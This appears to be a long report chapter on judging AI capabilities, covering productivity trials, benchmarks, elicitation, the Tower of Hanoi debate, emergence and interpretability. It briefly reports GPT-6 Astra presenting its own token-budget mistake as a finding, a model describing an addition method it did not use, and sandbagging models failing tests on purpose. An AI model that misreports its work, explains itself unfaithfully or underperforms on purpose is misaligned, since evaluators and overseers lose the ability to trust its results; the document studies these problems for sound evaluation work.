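This is consistent with the models being able to fix bugs. The developers knew their projects well and could work quickly without help. With AI, they had to explain the problem, wait, check the result and often correct it, which could take longer than doing the task themselves.

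The benchmark also measured something slightly different from what the developers needed. It counts a fix as correct if the program passes automated checks, but maintainers also care whether the code is clear and fits the rest of the project. When METR (2026) asked maintainers to review fixes that had passed, they would not have accepted many of them as they stood. METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit, because the models might do better with more elicitation or with comments from a reviewer.

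METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimated a 6% speedup overall and 25% for the developer who gained the most.

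These figures are probably too low. METR (2026) reports that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The tasks that AI helped with most were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR considers its new data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup, but thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 affect developers' speed.

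Asking people how much AI helps them is no substitute for measuring it. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers had been.

Mechanistic evidence could add little to the biology trial or the programming trials. How much a model helps depends on the user's skill, what the user could do without it and how long checking its output takes, none of which is in the model's weights. To find out whether people will do better with a model, an evaluator has to observe people using it.

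### Equal on the index, unequal at work

Epoch AI, a research group, had models do its staff's work without human help. It also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If the index measured everything that matters for such work, models with the same score should do it about equally well.

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch's staff also marked the models' work by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and both models met 65% of the requirements (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

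A month later, the newer versions of the two models again roughly tied on the index. But GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. Someone choosing between them by index score would have had no reason to expect such a gap. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of the six models compared fully met the standard on any task.

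Few benchmarks would catch some of the mistakes that models made in the October comparison. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's charts but still produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. Models did better on well-defined tasks such as data analysis, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks.

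A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model has done 65% of the job, because it may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have sent back the work on every October task. It had removed one task, making simple charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense for tracking what models can't yet do, but it makes the average lower than it would be for the staff's work as a whole. The scores also reflect the needs of a single organisation.

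The models produced this work themselves, so beginners who didn't know what to ask can't be the reason it wasn't good enough. The models may still have been capable of better work. A new employee who handed in a crowded chart would get comments and probably do better the second time. Epoch's scores measure how well the models work without that feedback.

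## Low test scores that understated ability

A small change to a prompt can greatly improve a model's performance. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, gave a version of GPT-3 two sets of school arithmetic problems, MultiArith and GSM8k. The model solved 17.7% of MultiArith and 10.4% of GSM8k when it had to answer at once, but 78.7% and 40.7% when they began its answer with "Let's think step by step". The weights were the same both times, so the first scores had greatly understated what the model could do.

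The added sentence made no real difference on two easier sets of single-calculation problems or on common-sense questions. This suggests that it helped by giving the model room to work through several steps. Results with worked examples support this explanation. The model solved 33.8% of MultiArith when given eight examples that showed only the answers, and 93.0% when given eight that also showed the reasoning.

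Some low scores had even less to do with ability. After the model responded, Kojima and colleagues used a second short prompt to get a final answer that a program could mark. On a set of yes-or-no questions, with no written reasoning, the model scored 12.7% with one such prompt and 54.3% with another. Guessing would get about half right, so the 12.7% can't measure what the model knew. Presumably many of its answers weren't in a form that the program recognised.

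A flat trend can mislead in the same way as a low score, by suggesting that making models larger will never help. Larger models typically did no better than smaller ones at joining the last letters of several words. But the version of GPT-3 that Kojima and colleagues tested on this task got 0.2% right when it answered directly and 57.6% when it reasoned first.

Gwern concluded from experiments with GPT-3 that sampling from a model can prove that it knows something but not that it doesn't. This is logically right, because someone may always find a better prompt, but each serious attempt that fails still makes it more likely that the ability is missing. Today's models usually write out their reasoning without being prompted, so asking them to matters less, but an evaluator still has to decide which tools to provide, how long the model may work and what form its answer must take.

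### Apple's puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, you move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the other $n-1$ back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

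$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1,$$

which is 127 for seven disks and 255 for eight.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on this puzzle and three others. They chose puzzles because they could increase the difficulty in small steps and check every move with a program. In one of the others, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

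All the models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks. As the models approached the size where they failed, they wrote less reasoning, although most were well within their 64,000-token limit. The number of moves alone didn't seem to explain the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

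In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the study devastating. He saw it as further support for his argument, which he had made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. He wrote that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957, so models that couldn't solve it had only a remote chance of leading to general intelligence. He acknowledged that many people also go wrong with eight disks, which weakens the argument, but replied that machines should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a sensible goal, but it doesn't support concluding that a model can't reason because it fails at eight disks, unless we would conclude the same about people.

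*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Claude Opus mostly wrote, is the best-known reply to Shojaee and colleagues and appeared within days. It identified a plain mistake in their River Crossing test. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. A perfect solver would also have failed, so these failures had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, meaning they were no evidence about the models' ability.

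Lawsen also argued that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write, so thirteen disks need

$$10 \times (2^{13} - 1) = 81{,}910$$

tokens, which is more than the models were allowed. But eight disks need only about 2,550. Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggested that they were choosing to stop, since some had written that they would leave off to keep the answer short.

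In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the largest towers, and responded to the rest of the criticism. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. This counts against Lawsen's suggestion that the models stopped to save space, because a model that did so should leave a list that is correct up to the point where it stops. To test whether random sampling caused the failures, they also had DeepSeek's model always pick its most likely token, and it failed slightly earlier.

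Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are common in training data and that they wanted to measure reasoning without tools. Marcus wasn't persuaded either, and wrote in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that Lawsen's reply only "allegedly" refuted the study. Both sides have a point, because they were testing different capabilities. Someone who wants the puzzle solved can rely on a model that writes the program, but a program the model could have memorised is poor evidence that it can keep track of the disks itself.

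### What later tests of the puzzles found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to separate the two explanations by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, which suggests that the length of the answer was not the whole problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally but without progress.

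Results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the puzzles with a boat for two, the same boat size Shojaee and colleagues had used in the three-pair puzzle that their models failed. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but that requires no real planning, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, in 197 trips. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So the number of moves was a poor measure of difficulty, and failing one River Crossing puzzle was weak evidence about whether a model could solve the next larger one.

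The apparent suddenness of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi also has a less dramatic explanation. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied long, repetitive tasks of this kind. They suppose that small errors in a model's attention build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task, $c$, and two numbers that they fit to the data, an error rate $r$ and the number of directions in which the model might plausibly go wrong. If there are two such directions, it simplifies to

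$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

Suppose a model solves seven-disk puzzles 80% of the time, and let $c$ be the number of moves. The formula predicts success rates of 99.9% for six disks, 33% for eight, 9% for nine and 2% for ten. Nothing in the model changes between six disks and ten. The drop looks like a collapse because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, and it generally fitted well, though it failed completely in one case. They offer the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

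This affects how to read a newer study on Apple's side of the argument, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, in which Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy again dropped sharply beyond some level of difficulty, often by more than 50%. They had assumed in advance that a model with a genuine algorithm would get worse gradually, and that an abrupt drop would indicate superficial pattern matching. But on the Tower of Hanoi, a model that applied the right algorithm and slipped on 1% of its moves would solve five disks about 73% of the time and eight disks about 8% of the time. Their own approximation for that puzzle, which gives each step a fixed chance of being right, also implies a steep drop. So we can't tell from the drop which kind of model we have.

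In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked only for the next move and the new position. To guard against slips, the program discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each call until one answer had appeared three more times than any other.

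If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and there is only one rival answer, the right one wins a vote with a required lead of $k$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. Without voting, it would be roughly one in $10^{455}$.

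Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate for a single move hardly changed as they added disks, so the moves themselves were not getting harder. Earlier models couldn't make hundreds of moves in a row without a mistake while their own output accumulated in their context. An evaluator who plans to use a model for long unsupervised work should know about this limitation. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and a program that ran the votes, so their result applies to the whole system and doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 mini could have devised the strategy.

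Newer models could soon solve larger puzzles. In December 2025, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reported that GPT-5-mini, working alone, solved 73% of a series of increasingly large Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues had described the models of early 2025 fairly accurately, but they were wrong to treat the size at which those models failed as a sign of a fundamental barrier.

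### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Evaluators also try to predict what a larger model will do from the results of smaller ones. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which such predictions would have failed. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend. For example, the version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters got about 80% of three-digit addition problems right, while the next largest, with 13 billion, got less than 10%.

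One of their cases shows the risk of explaining failures too quickly. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. OpenAI suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason, since it read text in only one direction and learned only to predict what came next. Google's PaLM, a larger model with the same kind of design and objective, did better than chance at 540 billion parameters. This refuted the limit that GPT-3's flat scores had seemed to confirm.

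Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected score is $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Answers with all ten tokens right |
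|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model whose per-token accuracy improves from 0.50 to 0.80 has made a great deal of progress, but its score rises only to 11%. The next improvement, from 0.80 to 0.99, is smaller, yet it raises the score to 90%. A small test can miss the early progress, because a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would score zero on 100 questions about nine times in ten.

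The table makes the strong assumption that errors are independent, as did LeCun's argument about compounding errors, and Raju and Netrapalli found that the corresponding formula fits long tasks badly. If a model with an accuracy of 0.80 made all its mistakes in the same fifth of its answers, it would score 80% instead of 11%. The table shows how a jump can arise, but evaluators shouldn't use it to calculate a real model's score.

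When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave GPT-3 models partial credit for sums that were nearly right, accuracy improved steadily with model size. When they used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the reported jumps in performance on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

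Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress, but they pointed out that jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to choose between a few answers. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues supported them in 2024, finding that on several tasks models scored no better than chance until their prediction error in training fell below a certain level, even under measures that would have registered partial progress. So all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

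A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter in practice. A bank transfer with one of its ten digits wrong is useless, so for that purpose the useful ability does arrive late and quickly. The objection is more helpful to someone who wants a warning, because before dismissing a score of zero, an evaluator can check whether answers are getting closer to correct or how much probability the model gives to the right one. Fine-tuning can also give a warning. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on a task made the jump appear in weaker models, which let them predict when models with up to four times as much training compute would succeed without fine-tuning.

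### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, scores fell as models grew. Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a competition to find such tasks and published the eleven winners in *Inverse Scaling* in 2023. Anyone extending those trends would have predicted even lower scores from the next models.

One winner asked whether a person had been right to take a bet. Imagine that Ana had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, took the bet and won. The bet was a bad one, since on average it would cost her

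$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 10 = 89$$

dollars, but it turned out well. The prompt first gave several worked examples in which the good bets won and the bad ones lost. These fitted two rules, judging a bet by its odds and judging it by its result. The smallest models picked up neither rule and guessed. Larger ones were good enough at learning from examples to pick up the easier rule, which was wrong for the final question, so their scores fell below chance.

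The falling scores were therefore a side effect of improving ability, and an even better model could be expected to work out the odds. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered these questions almost perfectly. Wei and another group of colleagues had meanwhile tried all eleven tasks on PaLM, which had about five times as much training compute as the largest models in the competition. Scores fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on only four. Worked examples or a chain of thought helped with some of the remaining downward trends.

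Six reversals out of eleven is a lot, but not enough to expect one every time. The recovery on bets was predictable because the fall could be explained by a simpler task that models learn first. An evaluator who has only the falling scores knows very little about whether they will recover.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasters face the same problem when they guess how long a low score will last. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, in late 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, which was more bullish than most forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

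*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares this and other forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen.

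The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

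Todd gives two other reasons for forecasting too little progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had assumed that it would fall partway back to the older trend. He had also thought about scores in the wrong way. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects another two points each time will be far too low. Similarly, early progress on the ten-token answer hardly shows in the score.

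Some forecasters erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development within about two years. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, their preliminary estimate was 75%. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was much closer than the forecasts of people who expected very little to change.

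Most of these misses have the same cause, the faster trend after 2024, so they shouldn't count as separate failures of judgement. Nobody can tell from one such period whether forecasters will underestimate progress in the next. Most of the misses also concern test scores. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

### Failures that do count

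Even so, some failures are good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but only if the evaluator has made a serious attempt to elicit it. This requires enough time, tools that match the claim, and an answer format the model can manage. Otherwise, a capable model might easily have failed too.

The failure also has to be repeated. Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples from each model for each size of puzzle. If a model could succeed on one attempt in ten, the chance that all 25 would fail is

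$$0.9^{25} \approx 7\%,$$

so 25 failures are good evidence against even that modest ability. If it could succeed on one attempt in a hundred, all 25 would fail 78% of the time. That may not matter for a puzzle, but it could for a dangerous capability that a user needs to bring out only once. Repetition also has to include different prompts and problems, because 25 attempts with the same bad prompt may all fail for the same reason.

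Finally, a person, another model or a simple program must have passed the test with the same information, limits and marking. This check would have exposed the impossible River Crossing puzzles at once. It is also why GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network became more informative when later models succeeded.

Sometimes the best comparison is between two results from the same model. In the reversal curse experiment, GPT-3 could answer questions that followed the order of the training sentences, so it had clearly learned from them. Its failure on the reversed questions was therefore good evidence of a specific gap. Researchers later reduced the problem by changing the training, so even a well-established failure applies to a particular model, trained and tested in a particular way.

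All these checks assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model that was sandbagging could fail every well-designed test, no matter how often the evaluator repeated it or how many other models had passed.

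## How far interpretability reaches in 2026

Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it is failing on purpose. Anyone who has the weights can record every number the model computes, but interpretability researchers have only partly succeeded in working out what those numbers mean.

### From activations to explanations

The simplest tool is a probe. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number in one of these lists by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using cases they have labelled, so a probe can find only what they thought to look for.

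Researchers would also like to discover what a model represents without having to guess first. Examining neurons one at a time doesn't help much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that tries to recover these combinations. Researchers train it to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary:

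$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is one combination of neurons, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any moment. The term $b$ is the same for every input. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of too many features. People or language models then label each feature by reading the passages where it is most active.

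Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a feature that Anthropic found this way in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or when the model received a picture of it. It reached its highest values only when the input mentioned or showed the bridge. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This kind of intervention, called *steering*, shows that a feature can affect what a model writes, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at its ordinary strength.

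A list of features doesn't explain how they work together. To study this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used *attribution graphs* in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They worked in four steps.

1. They trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for most of the original's neurons.
2. For each prompt, they copied the original's attention patterns into the replacement and added corrections wherever its activations were wrong.
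3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next token, removed the weak links and grouped features with related meanings.
4. They returned to the original model, suppressed or strengthened a group of features, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the intermediate step rather than only recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut was operating at the same time.

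Lindsey and colleagues found several such paths in parallel for almost every prompt. A model may therefore both reason and use shortcuts in producing a single word, so an evaluator who finds a shortcut hasn't shown that the model lacks a more general method.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a medical example from the same research. The model read about a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and nausea, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, it chose decreased appetite instead, which fits a bile duct disorder. The model had evidently used a diagnosis it had not written down. But this was a textbook case, and an evaluator would need many harder ones to judge how well the model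 can diagnose.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer "36+59" without writing out any working. Lindsey and colleagues found two main paths inside the model. One produced a rough total near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the answer's last digit, 5. Together these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method schools teach. But the graph for this conversation contained the same two paths as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do them by a separate process in training. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model's description of its own method, even when the answer is right and the model has no reason to mislead.

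The graphs also provide some evidence of how widely the model can use this ability. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in texts that contain no plus sign. In one, a list of academic references, the next token was the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives

$$1959 + 36 = 1995.$$

When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of costs and a table of astronomical measurements. A model that had only memorised written sums would be unlikely to reuse part of its method in such different contexts.

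A model that adds using these two paths, one for the rough total and one for the last digit, should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten. For 36 + 59, if the rough total came out at 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, not the correct 95. Lindsey and colleagues did not report testing for this error, but an evaluator could easily do so.

### Planning a rhyme

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a second line that rhymed. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". Since the model writes one token at a time, they expected it to improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

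Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the poem's first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They then inserted a planned word, either "rabbit" or "green", at the same point in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, usually adjusting the rest of the line so that the word made sense.

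This is good evidence that a model trained to predict the next token can still prepare for later ones, and it is more convincing because the researchers had expected the opposite. But planning a line of verse is much simpler than planning a project, and they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the replacement model lacked features for some of the words.

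All these examples are successes that the researchers chose to publish. Attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. A capability test may involve thousands of prompts and answers thousands of words long, so nobody could examine a whole test this way.

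### A board made of local rules

Researchers have had longer to examine Othello-GPT, the small network whose encoded board Grzankowski counted as a real spark of intelligence. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on move lists from 20 million random games, without giving it the rules or a board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

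They used a behavioural test to rule out memorisation. They removed every game that began with one particular first move out of the four possible, a quarter of all possible games, and retrained the network. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues next trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, little better than the same probes on an untrained network. More complex probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. They concluded that the network encoded the board, but not in a linear form.

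That conclusion about the form was mistaken. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes were then right more than 99% of the time. The network did use a simple code, and the earlier probes had failed because researchers had trained them on the wrong categories. Researchers can therefore underestimate what a network represents when a probe fails, as they can underestimate what a model can do when they use a bad prompt.

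Later work examined how the network keeps track of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 finding that many neurons follow narrow rules. One neuron's rule is that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. The researchers who found these rules guessed that the network had learned many such rules instead of one short algorithm.

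Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, simple rules about the board accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. To check that the neurons did what the rules described, they chose, for each square, two patterns that would make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They then disabled the neurons for the first pattern. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the first pattern and in 0.76% of those with the second.

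The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but 7.7% is a small share. Singh and colleagues infer that the network also predicts legal moves in ways they have not found.

The network almost never chooses an illegal move, although its reliance on hundreds of local rules might suggest that it would break down in unusual positions. The rules and whatever else it uses cover nearly every position that can arise. To predict where it fails, an evaluator would need to know which positions they don't cover, and nobody has a complete list of the rules.

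### Abilities that appear inside first

Researchers can sometimes detect an ability before it raises a test score. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher went on holiday and forgot to stop training a network that seemed only to memorise its training examples. After much more training, the network suddenly began to solve new examples, a change now called *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues investigated this in the small network that adds numbers which wrap around, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. By the end of training, it had learned to treat each number as an angle around a circle. To add $a$ and $b$, it scores every possible answer $c$ roughly as follows:

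$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Here $k$ ranges over a few speeds of rotation, and each $\alpha_k$ is a positive constant. At the right answer, $a+b-c$ is zero or a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1 and the score is at its maximum. At a wrong answer, the cosines are out of step and partly cancel.

Once they knew this, the researchers went back to earlier stages of training and removed everything except these waves from the network's output. Over thousands of rounds of training, the stripped-down output predicted new sums increasingly well, while the full output still scored poorly on them because of memorised answers.

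This would have been a useful warning, but Nanda and colleagues could follow the circuit's growth only because they had already worked out its final form. Someone who watches a large model train without knowing what method it will end up with has nothing so definite to measure.

In 2024 Core Francisco Park and colleagues found hidden abilities in small networks that generate images. In one experiment, the training data included large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. For part of the training, the network produced the wrong picture when asked for a small blue circle, but drew it correctly when the researchers steered the activations towards "small" and "blue". It had learned to combine size and colour before it could do so in response to an ordinary request.

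Exaggerating the request, in effect asking for something bluer than blue, also brought out the ability. This didn't require looking inside the network, so an evaluator with a good enough range of prompts might have discovered the ability from behaviour alone.

Steering is evidence of a hidden ability only if it produces a correct result. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally declines to answer questions about people it doesn't recognise, such as Michael Batkin, an invented person. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that he plays chess. The steering stopped the model from declining, but didn't uncover any knowledge about Batkin because there was none.

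### What the tools miss

Sparse autoencoders have been less useful in practice than researchers hoped. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether they improve probes, especially where ordinary probes should struggle because examples are scarce, some labels are wrong, or the data has changed since training. Probes built on sparse autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The paper does not rule out other uses for sparse autoencoders.

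*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a similar result for transcoders, the kind of replacement that attribution graphs depend on. A small number of the model's own neurons, with a simple trained correction to their output, matched the full model's predictions better than transcoders did, although transcoders were better at rebuilding its activations. Some of the structure that transcoders capture therefore makes no difference to what the model writes, and an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do could waste a lot of time interpreting that structure.

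Researchers can also explain the same behaviour in several ways. The survey by Barez and colleagues, which covers methods up to mid-2026, gives the example of small networks that learn group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a row of objects. One team published an explanation of how the networks did this in 2023. A second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that included them. These were careful studies of tiny networks on a task with exact rules, so we should expect early explanations of large models to need revision too.

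The most serious difficulty for capability judgements is what Barez and colleagues call the *proxy fidelity problem*. Researchers often study a simplified stand-in for a model, which may compute the same outputs by a different method. They can check whether a mechanism found in the stand-in is also in the original model by intervening on the original, but if they find no mechanism, they have nothing to check for, and the original may still contain one.

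This doubt remains even when the two models' outputs match closely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers call a transcoder faithful when its outputs match the original's, which is a behavioural test. Two different mechanisms that always give the same output would both pass. Even the tools for looking inside a model therefore depend on behavioural evidence, as Friedman and Duede would expect.

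Partial coverage makes negative findings weaker still. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computations. Suppose that such a circuit was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would certainly recognise it. Even then, it would find nothing 70% of the time if the circuit existed, and always if it didn't, so the likelihood ratio is

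$$\frac{0.7}{1} = 0.7.$$

An evaluator who initially gave the circuit a 50% chance of existing should still give it about 41%. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report exactly which parts of the model they searched.

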